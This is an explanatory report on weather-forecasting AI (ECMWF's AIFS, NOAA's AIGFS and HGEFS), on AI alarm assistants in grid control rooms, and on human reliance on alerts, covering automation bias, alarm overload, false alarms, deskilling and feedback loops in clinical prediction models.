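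ECMWF could in principle keep the analysis and replace all the longer physics-based forecasts with AI, but this would still leave a large physics-based operation in place. The AI forecasts would need little computing, since AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. However, the analysis and the estimate of its uncertainty took about 44% of the daily computing that Buizza and colleagues listed for 2018, and the forecasts took 47%. The forecasts' share is probably larger today because the ensemble has a finer grid.

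Because AIFS and IFS start from the same analysis, IFS is also a less complete fallback than it appears. IFS can replace AIFS if AIFS crashes, but if bad satellite data corrupt the analysis, both forecasts may be wrong, and a forecaster might take their agreement as confirmation.

An upgrade to one system can also harm the other. Before ECMWF introduced a new version of IFS in 2026, Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, tested the existing AIFS on the new analysis. Errors in temperature 2 metres above ground rose by up to 20%, although AIFS had not changed. The new analysis differed from the ones AIFS was trained on.

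The team solved most of the problem by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. They used experimental analyses from the new IFS for mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. Arctic temperature forecasts remained slightly less accurate. The team attributes this to limited winter data on sea ice; December was the only northern winter month in the set.

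ECMWF therefore upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. AIFS version 2 was adapted to the new analysis and added wave forecasts, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than those of the new IFS. The developers also made its large-scale tropical circulation more realistic. This did not directly improve its scores, so a centre that accepted changes on scores alone might have rejected it.

ECMWF's instructions for testing the new ensemble told users to review only forecasts from 14 April onwards because earlier ones might not be representative. That left four weeks of forecasts to review, the minimum Buizza and colleagues gave for running a new version of IFS alongside the old one when the resolution stays the same. Four weeks in spring are enough to find broken files but are little help in judging forecasts of hurricanes or winter storms, for which users have to rely on longer tests on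 past weather.

The link between the systems also complicates a rollback. If ECMWF had to restore the old IFS, it would also have to restore the old AIFS or know how version 2 performs on the old analysis. ECMWF published scorecards comparing version 2's performance from the old and new analyses between January and March 2026. It would need this evidence to choose between those options, whether or not it made the scorecards for that purpose.

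On the same day, ECMWF stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, four experimental AI models from other developers. None had operational status there, so anyone who depended on those runs had to make other arrangements.

AI models depend on the older systems for their training and their starting states. Daryl Kleist of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told CBS News that much of AI models' gain in skill comes from training on analyses, many of which the older systems produced. AIFS ENS also takes the small differences between its members' starting states from the physics-based ensemble. Lang and Magnusson suspect that these differences are too large for a model with smaller errors, which would explain why AIFS ENS forecasts spread too widely in the upper air.

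Researchers are trying to remove the dependence by training models to forecast directly from satellite, balloon and weather station observations, without an analysis. If such a model worked well, it and a physics-based system would be better fallbacks for each other, because a faulty analysis would affect only one of them. But the model would also have to do the work the analysis does now, so a weather service would need to test what happens when an instrument gradually becomes inaccurate, a satellite fails, or a new satellite starts sending data that the model has never seen. If developers use past analyses as the right answers in training, the model may also learn their errors, even though it can then run without an analysis.

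### NOAA launches with a known weakness

NOAA, which includes the National Weather Service, launched three systems in December 2025. Their physics-based counterparts are the Global Forecast System (GFS) and its ensemble, GEFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, described the new systems two months before the launch:

| System | What it consists of | Overall result before launch |
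|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | Google DeepMind's GraphCast, fine-tuned partly on NOAA's own analyses | Generally better than GFS |
| AIGEFS | An ensemble of 31 AI forecasts | About as good as GEFS |
| HGEFS | The 31 AI forecasts and 31 from GEFS | Better than either ensemble alone |

One AIGFS forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing that GFS needs. AIGFS also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than GFS at five to six days ahead, but its intensity forecasts were somewhat worse. HGEFS similarly predicted tracks better than GEFS but intensity worse. NOAA acknowledged the weaker intensity forecasts in its launch announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, and promised to address them in future versions.

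A little arithmetic shows how a blend can be better than both its parts on most measures and still be worse than one of them on intensity. Let the physics-based forecast have a typical error of 1 and the AI forecast a typical error of *r*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. If neither is systematically too high or too low, the mean squared error of their average is

$$\frac{1+r^2+2\rho r}{4}$$

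Suppose *ρ* is 0.6. If the two forecasts are equally good, the result is 0.8, so averaging them reduces the squared error by 20%. If the AI forecast's typical error is more than about 23% larger than that of the physics-based forecast, the result is above 1, and users would be better off with the physics-based forecast alone. Blending therefore helps most when the two systems are similarly good and make different mistakes.

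The hybrid can also give worse probabilities. Suppose 12 of the 31 GEFS members show a storm becoming a major hurricane and none of the 31 AI members does. GEFS gives a probability of 39%, but the hybrid gives 19% because it counts 12 of 62 members. An emergency manager who acts at 30% would act on the GEFS forecast but not on the hybrid forecast. If the AI half failed one night and the service fell back on GEFS, the probability would double without any change in the weather. A service could avoid this by using only the physics-based members for intensity forecasts until the AI members improve.

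It is hard to say how long the public evaluation of these systems lasted. According to a NOAA development log, the project's AI models had their first real-time demonstrations in May 2025, and AIGFS launched in December. That makes about seven months of real-time experience, but the dates don't show how long the final versions ran. In October, Wang and colleagues still expected a more comprehensive review of the results within a few weeks. If that schedule held, the review came shortly before the launch. In 2020, by comparison, NOAA staff evaluated an upgrade of the physics-based GEFS using two and a half years of forecasts for past weather and 45 individual cases.

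Routine public verification came half a year after the launch, when the Atlantic hurricane season had just begun. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced two verification websites on 17 June 2026. *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, by Shi, Bentley and colleagues, gives 16 June as the date the AIGFS part went live. It also calls standardised verification critical to building trust in the models, which is a good argument for having it ready at launch. The websites are a limited safeguard. A disclaimer on NOAA's *Global Models* page warns that the page is not operational and that staff do not monitor it around the clock, so a rule for withdrawing a model at night could not depend on it.

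Version 1.1 of AIGFS followed on 27 July 2026. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), the developers made three changes:

- They replaced the squared error at each grid point, which penalises a slightly misplaced storm twice, with a measure that compares weather patterns of different sizes around the globe. It also scores wind by speed and direction.
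- They fine-tuned the model on four years of NOAA's own analyses.
- They trained it to forecast up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions.

The notice says the changes improved cyclone intensity and precipitation forecasts and reduced blurring at long lead times, but it gives no figures. NOAA's development log says version 1.0 had a similar new measure and intensity forecasts comparable to GFS's. That conflicts with the launch announcement, so the official notice is the better guide.

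Despite its version number, version 1.1 is close to a new model, because training towards a different measure can change its behaviour everywhere. Yet the National Weather Service issued the notice at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time for a forecast cycle with a start time of 8 a.m. that day. It was more cautious with the physics-based GFS. Its *Soliciting Comments through May 14, 2025 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2025) gave users a month to comment on a smaller upgrade. For the next major version of GFS, the Weather Service planned to read the comments before deciding whether to go ahead, and then to give 30 days' notice.

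Without advance notice of the upgrade, a forecaster who had learned to correct version 1.0's intensity errors could have applied the old correction and made the new forecast worse in the middle of the hurricane season. Short notice may not matter to users whose software reads the new files without trouble.

### AI guidance at the National Hurricane Center

At NOAA's National Hurricane Center, human forecasters still write the official forecasts. They consult many models, which they call guidance, and decide how much weight to give each. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that staff and partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions in 2025. Forecasters then began adding the tools to their guidance during the season as they gained experience.

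In its verification of the 2025 season, the National Hurricane Center found that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecast at short range. The center also reports that its official track forecasts were more accurate than their five-year average at every lead time and beat most other models. Its intensity forecasts had larger errors than their five-year average, especially when storms strengthened rapidly, although they predicted such strengthening better than the models did.

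Slides from NOAA show that DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other individual model. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had a track error of 11 nautical miles (about 20 km). However, forecasters could use DeepMind's output that season, so these figures do not show how well they would have done without it.

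Forecasters need a model to be consistent between runs as well as accurate on average. ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026) reports that the official forecast was the most consistent from one run to the next. An emergency manager may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast to one that moves the expected landfall back and forth, because evacuating the wrong stretch of coast leaves less time for people elsewhere.

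ECMWF's AI model shows why a weather service should accept a model for particular uses rather than as a whole. In an unofficial comparison for 2025 across the Atlantic and Pacific, ECMWF's and DeepMind's models both predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the official forecasts. But Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's model had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, which normally means it did no better than a simple statistical forecast.

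DeepMind's model was also the best publicly available track guidance in 2026 up to 6 September, according to unofficial figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A second season is valuable because it tests the model on storms that formed after it earned its reputation. But Google controls the model, so the center needs to know when Google changes it, and its forecasters must be able to work without it if it becomes unavailable.

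### Complement, blend or replace

These cases follow two patterns. AIFS, AIGFS and DeepMind's model complement existing systems, while HGEFS blends old and new into one product. A third pattern is replacement, which neither ECMWF nor NOAA has yet applied to its main physics-based global model. The National Weather Service does have a procedure for retiring conventional models, however. In 2025 it proposed replacing several regional models with a newer system and gave users a month to object (*Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model*, 2025). Under this procedure, ending the old service is a separate decision, as it should be, because a new model can be good enough to offer before it can replace the old one.

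The evidence a service should demand depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | Before acceptance | Reason to withdraw or change course |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | The new system is better at something users need, and its weaknesses are public | It is no longer better at that task, or users rely on it where it is weak |
| Blend | The combination beats its best part on each quantity it reports, and its probabilities are calibrated | One part fails or gets worse, and the remaining members need different calibration |
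| Replacement | The new system is no worse, within a margin fixed beforehand, on anything users rely on, including rare events | Any important loss appears while the service can still restart the old system |

An AI system that complements the old one is the easiest to withdraw because the old forecasts are still arriving. If the AI system replaces the old one, the service should keep the old system ready to restart for at least a full year, so that the new one runs through every season, and preferably longer if dangerous events are rare. The service also has to check that nothing else depends on the old system. AIFS would fail this check as a replacement for the whole of IFS, however good its scores, because it needs the analysis that IFS produces.

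Withdrawal rules need different time limits for different faults. Software can detect a missing file or negative rainfall within minutes and switch to the fallback automatically. A decline in accuracy takes much longer to recognise. Suppose the ratio between the two systems' errors varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15%, and four successive days contain as much information as one independent day. A 20% rise in one system's errors would then exceed twice the statistical uncertainty after about nine days, while a 5% rise would take almost five months to do so. A service should therefore decide in advance how large a decline would justify withdrawal, and it should test changes to the input data before they go live, as ECMWF did in 2026.

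The centres have published only some of these criteria. For the physics-based IFS, ECMWF's 2018 rules allow a new version if it improves the forecasts, makes the simulated Earth more realistic or adds useful products. Buizza and colleagues explain that the centre considers all three, and that a version with little or no effect on accuracy can pass. The rules guide the centre's judgement but set no pass mark. For AIFS, the centre has published scorecards, known faults, test periods and the model's dependence on IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes how representatives of its member states review a yearly evaluation of the centre's forecasts, but a yearly review is too slow to catch a model that suddenly gets worse. NOAA has published the strengths and weaknesses of its AI models, and its consultations on GFS show how users can influence a change before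 it happens.

ECMWF's launch announcement and upgrade instructions for AIFS do not give a minimum score for acceptance, name a fallback or state how large an error would lead to withdrawal. The National Weather Service's notice for AIGFS version 1.1 also omits all three. The centres may have such rules internally, but users cannot plan around rules they have not seen. A flood agency that relies on AIFS should therefore decide for itself which forecast it will use if AIFS is late or wrong, and who on the night shift can order the change.

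## What happens when people come to rely on the alerts?

A night shift can switch away from a faulty forecast only if somebody notices the fault. That person's errors depend on the AI's, so human review is a weaker final safeguard than organisations often assume. They reason that if the AI advises and a human decides, a mistake has to get past both, which has the same flaw as the argument for two redundant channels. Operators look where the alerts point and may stop looking elsewhere. They can also receive more alerts than they can handle, stop believing them, or get out of practice at working without them.

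Operators in electricity control rooms continuously balance supply and demand and restore service after faults. They depend on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once.

### AI in the grid control room

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity load. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the council uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find the faulty input data behind odd market prices, because its existing rules could miss such errors for more than six months.

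ERCOT lists real-time advice from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only as a potential use. In an emergency, a model might recommend actions such as cutting power to some customers to protect the rest of the grid. But ERCOT warns that language models have limited reliability in critical applications because they are probabilistic.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) demonstrated a prototype alarm-handling tool called aLLarMa in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). An operator types a question in plain English, such as one asking for all voltage alarms, and gets a table, a diagram of the network and a written explanation. The tool can also find "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. It gives novices more context than it gives experts, and a 2026 update added basic suggested actions.

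EPRI says that it keeps operational data separate from the language model and that built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers. That is a strong claim to make without test results. Even if every row in the table is genuine, the software could misread the question and leave out a substation, and the operator would see no sign that anything was missing.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing a similar alarm tool called SEA-IT, which runs on a utility's own computers. In *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), the project's engineering lead lists obstacles to using AI in grid operation, including scarce training data and extreme cases the AI has not encountered.

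CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing mental load among the challenges that AI might ease. However, no published results from 2025 or 2026 seem to show whether operators respond faster or make fewer mistakes with a language-model alarm assistant. EPRI and Choi describe what their tools do, but not how operators perform with them. The best evidence on how people respond to such tools therefore comes from other settings.

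### Following the machine, and trusting its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong output even when better information is available, or to miss an event because the system did not flag it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students responded to events shown on gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that usually pointed out the events. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when the gauges contradicted them.

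These figures show how much protection a human check can lose. Let *m* be the share of events that the aid misses, and let *k* be the chance that the person also misses an event when the aid is silent. If the person catches everything that the aid flags, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m\,k$$

Suppose the aid misses 10% of events. An analyst who assumed the person was as watchful with the aid as without it would set *k* to 3% and expect the pair to miss 0.3% of events. With *k* at 41%, the pair misses 4.1%, which is worse than the person alone. The aid would reduce the number of missed events only if it missed fewer than about 7% of events itself. These figures come from students in a short experiment, and grid operators tired from a twelve-hour shift would miss more than 3% unaided. Still, a safety analysis has to use the operator's miss rate with the aid present, which can't be found by testing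 the operator and the aid separately.

Grid operators have made this kind of error with conventional software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without any indication. For more than an hour, while important transmission lines went out of service, operators did not know that they had stopped receiving alarms. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A simple signal showing that the alarm software was running would have exposed the failure, but it would not reveal that an AI model had missed something while running normally.

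Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group classified 80% and 20% correctly.

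One reason people stop checking alerts is that checking takes effort, which seems wasted when the aid is reliable and skipping the check usually gives the same result. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, suggests a social reason in comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Someone who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel less risky. An organisation can make this worse by investigating bad outcomes only when someone overruled the AI.

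### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Operators with automation bias check too little, but operators can also receive more alarms than they have time to check. Each alarm takes time to read, understand and either act on or dismiss. If alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, the operator has to skip some and may miss an important one.

In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. However careful they were, they could not have assessed each one. The alarms came from conventional equipment, and the accident led engineers to treat alarm rates as a serious design question.

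Two widely used documents now give target rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their authors had process plants such as refineries in mind, but a grid control room can use the same figures as a yardstick. The long-term averages for one operator are roughly as follows:

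| Average alarm rate | Per day | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | about 150 | Very likely acceptable |
| One every 5 minutes | about 300 | The most an operator can manage |
| One every 2 minutes | 720 | Likely to be too demanding |
| More than one a minute | over 1,440 | Very likely unacceptable |

An AI alert stream can use up this allowance surprisingly quickly. If it watches *N* pieces of equipment, checks each one *c* times a day and raises a false alert in a fraction *F* of checks, then

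$$\text{false alerts per day}=N\,c\,F$$

Suppose an operator already receives an alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The utility adds a model that monitors 500 transformers and gives a false alert in 0.1% of checks. If the model checks each transformer once an hour, it adds 12 alerts a day, and the total of 156 is still close to the acceptable level. If engineers set it to check every five minutes to gain lead time, it adds 144 alerts a day at the same false alarm rate. The total is then 288, nearly the maximum one operator can manage. At two minutes per alarm, the time spent on alarms rises from 20% of the shift to 40%.

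In practice, a false alert would often persist from one check to the next, and good software would show it only once, so the real increase would be smaller. A utility can measure the increase by counting the alerts in shadow mode, as the Philadelphia hospital did with P-WIN.

Average alarm rates also hide the busiest periods. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that floods occupy less than about 1% of the time. A storm can damage several power lines at once, and an AI model that monitors those lines will add its alerts in the same few minutes. If the old system produces eight alarms in ten minutes and the AI adds four, the operator has a flood to deal with, even though the daily total barely changes.

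An AI assistant could also reduce the operator's load by grouping the alarms that come from one fault. If a failed line sets off 12 alarms, one message about the line is much easier to handle. But if the assistant mistakenly included an alarm from a second, unrelated fault, the grouping would hide that fault, and the operator would have little reason to look for it. Grouping creates more opportunity for automation bias, so testers should count the real faults it hides as well as the reduction in alarms.

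Assistants that respond only to questions, such as aLLarMa, add no alarms. But they take time to use, because someone has to type the question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it. That may be worthwhile when an operator is investigating a recurring fault during a quiet period, but too slow when alarms are arriving every few seconds.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

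People who can keep up with their alarms may still decide that most are not worth a response. Laboratory research by James Bliss, summarised in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. About one in eleven alarms from the detector described at the beginning was real. If its operator responded to a random 9% of alarms, only about 9 of every 100 dangerous events would get a response, even though the detector caught 99. Real operators would do better by using other clues to choose which alarms to follow up, but they could still ignore far more real alarms than engineers could add by raising the detector's hit rate.

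The best field evidence on whether false alarms lead to more deaths comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They estimated that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally. In their view, the National Weather Service therefore could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

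Casualty records are indirect evidence, because they do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of each event about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, but the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. If false alarms do reduce the response, it is apparently not because households keep an accurate count of them. The counties may also differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

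Lim and colleagues found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, and neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

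The south-eastern survey had less chance of detecting an effect than its size suggests. The false alarm ratio averaged about 87%, and around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Very few lived in counties with a low ratio, so there was little to compare the high-ratio counties with. But Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that also found false alarms did not noticeably weaken the response.

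The evidence on the public is therefore mixed, and a warning service should not assume that false alarms are either harmless or ruinous. Control room operators are probably more likely than the public to start ignoring alerts after false alarms. A household may receive one or two tornado warnings a year and never learn whether a tornado touched down nearby. An operator sees the same alert many times a week and usually finds out within minutes whether it was real, so they can quickly learn to ignore one that is often false. No comparable field study of grid operators supports this inference, so utilities would have to check it by recording how response times change over the months after they introduce a new alert.

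### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

When an AI system fails, its users have to do the work themselves, and they may have become worse at it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from about three months before it was introduced and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before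 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should make adenomas rarer, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall, although there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

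Critics doubt that AI caused the whole drop. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation and other trends could explain the result, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

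The remedy depends on whether the doctors lost a skill or a habit. Doctors who no longer recognise a flat adenoma need retraining, while those who recognise it but have got used to searching less carefully may only need a reminder that the software is off.

A newer trial found no loss of either kind. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

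| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software, but their results afterwards were no different from their results before it. The experienced doctors hardly changed at all. This trial was planned in advance and covered 5,013 examinations, so it seriously challenges the Polish result, but it does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones alternated between days with and without it. Any lost skill might also involve adenomas smaller than 5 mm. Some evidence even points the other way. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation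 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it.

Even if the Polish drop is real, AI could still help patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises by 8.1 points when AI is on and falls by 6.0 points when it is off, average detection improves as long as AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations.

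The same calculation would mislead a grid operator. The days without AI in Poland were ordinary days, chosen by the calendar, but a control room is most likely to lose its AI, or find that it can't be trusted, during a storm, a cyberattack or a situation missing from the training data. Even if the AI is available 99% of the time, the other 1% might contain most of the danger. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, warns that as data centres and other new loads make the grid too complex for people to follow, reliance on AI could condition operators not to understand it at all.

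### Remedies and the evidence for them

The approach with the best experimental support is to show people how uncertain an alert is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a forecast and advice from a decision aid. Slightly reducing the aid's false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. A control room could show "30% chance of overload within an hour" instead of a red light, if the probabilities are calibrated. However, operators in an alarm flood may not have time to weigh percentages, and the study's participants were not under that kind of pressure.

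ERCOT hopes that explainable AI, which shows, for example, how much each input contributed to a prediction, will make its experts more willing to trust machine learning. But greater trust is useful only when the output is right, so a test of explanations should measure whether operators reject more of the wrong outputs as well as whether they accept more outputs overall.

Staged authority means giving an AI system more power to act only where mistakes do little harm, or after its performance has justified that power. Stewart and colleagues suggest that customer energy reports can tolerate a good deal of automation, while automatic protection of the grid may need a fallback and manual conditions. This is an untested engineering argument, but staged authority limits the damage from a wrong output whatever the operator does. Under such a scheme, aLLarMa's step from answering questions to suggesting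 actions would need new evidence, because an operator can act on a bad suggestion much faster than on a bad table. A confirmation button adds little protection if the operator has ten seconds to decide and no independent information, so the utility should assess such a system as automatic in practice.

The evidence that regular practice without the AI preserves skill is weaker than one might expect. After doctors in Poland began using the software, they still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection fell. If AI caused that drop, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Drills may work better if they include feedback on what the person missed, which ordinary unaided work seldom provides. Budzyń and colleagues propose studying "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves, for instance by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's.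 Drills are also useful for measuring skill, whether or not they preserve it. A utility can run the same simulated blackout every six months, with the assistant switched off, to find out whether its operators are getting slower.

The Norwegian trial is good evidence for measuring the person and the system together. The same software helped inexperienced doctors but made no clear difference to experienced ones, which no test of the software alone could have predicted. A utility could run a similar trial in its training simulator, giving operators comparable shifts with and without the assistant. The scenarios should include some where the assistant is right, some where it is wrong, and some where it fails to flag a real fault. The last kind gives a direct estimate of *k*, the chance that the operator misses a fault when the assistant has missed it.

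Failures must be rare in such a test, because operators who see the assistant fail every few minutes will start checking everything. If the assistant fails in 2% of cases, a utility that wants to observe 60 failures needs 3,000 cases. At six cases an hour, that takes 500 hours of simulation, or 25 hours for each of 20 operators, which the utility could spread over a year or two of regular training. If the operators caught all 60 failures, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound on *k* of about 5%. The actual bound would be somewhat higher, because 60 responses from 20 people are not fully independent.

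## How do warnings distort the evidence by which they are judged?

In a working control room, an alert that helps an operator prevent an overload leaves the same log entry as a false alarm. Nobody there knows which faults are real, whereas the instructor in a training simulator does.

Whether a warning distorts the evidence depends on what the system predicts. Forecasting a storm does not change its path, so weather centres can compare their forecasts with what the storm did. Hospitals, however, predict which patients will get worse and then treat them, which changes the outcome. Such warnings create feedback loops, in which a system's output alters the events or data later used to judge or retrain it. Feedback can make a correct alert look false or a wrong prediction look right, or corrupt the data developers use to train the next version.

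When treatment prevents the event that an alert predicted, the correct alert looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The record then shows 20 alerts followed by sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, although 20 of the 80 were correct. If another 10 patients developed sepsis without an alert, the hit rate would appear to be 20 out of 30 (67%) instead of 40 out of 50 (80%). With a perfect treatment, it would appear to be zero, and the record would look the same as if the model had been useless.

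A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. If a model gives a patient a 95% chance of dying and doctors therefore end intensive treatment, the death counts as a correct prediction, even if the patient would otherwise have lived. Sepsis alerts can have a milder effect. An alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to identify sepsis. A patient whose organs are failing for another reason could then be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted.

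The two effects can cancel out. If alerts prevented 20 cases of sepsis but caused 20 extra cases to be recorded, recorded sepsis would still follow 40 of the 100 alerts, and evaluators would see neither effect.

Warnings also corrupt training data through a feedback loop that takes longer to appear. Developers retrain a model on recent records, in which many high-risk patients stayed well because the previous version had warned staff about them.

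### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) traces the word to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that aim to bring about action. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) credits the term "performative prediction" to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others.

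Developers usually look for the model settings *θ* that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that this approach assumes the model's predictions have no effect on the data. If they do have an effect, the data come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on which model is in use, and the expected error is

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

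Here *z* is one case, such as a patient's measurements and outcome, and $\ell$ is the model's error on that case. The model's settings *θ* appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the outcomes. A developer can therefore reduce the error by predicting better or by making outcomes more predictable, and the second may be bad for patients.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would leave it unchanged:

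$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,E_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable model correctly predicts what happens when people act on its predictions, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between needing accurate predictions and wanting to steer events towards a particular outcome. A hospital predicts sepsis to prevent it, so it should care more about how many patients fall ill than about whether the score matched the outcome.

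### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

In a hypothetical group of similar patients, each has a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment. The hospital sends an alert whenever a model's risk score is at least 30%, and treatment after an alert halves the risk. Developers train the first version of the model on patients from before the alerts began, and each later version on patients treated under the previous one.

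| Version in use | Score it gives these patients | Alert? | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20% |

The second version has correctly learned that 20% of these patients developed sepsis, but that was with treatment prompted by the first version's alerts. The new score is below the threshold, so the alerts and the treatment stop and the risk returns to 40%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 more develop sepsis than under the first version, although the patients and the disease are the same.

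Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. They compare it to concluding that people no longer need flu vaccines because flu has become rare among the vaccinated. In another of their examples, a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If developers then train the next model on the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's danger.

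In practice the swings would probably be smaller, because doctors would treat some of these patients without an alert. Keeping the older records helps only partly. If the developers in the example trained on equal numbers of patients from before and after the first version, the score would be about 30%, right at the threshold, so whether a patient got an alert would depend on chance.

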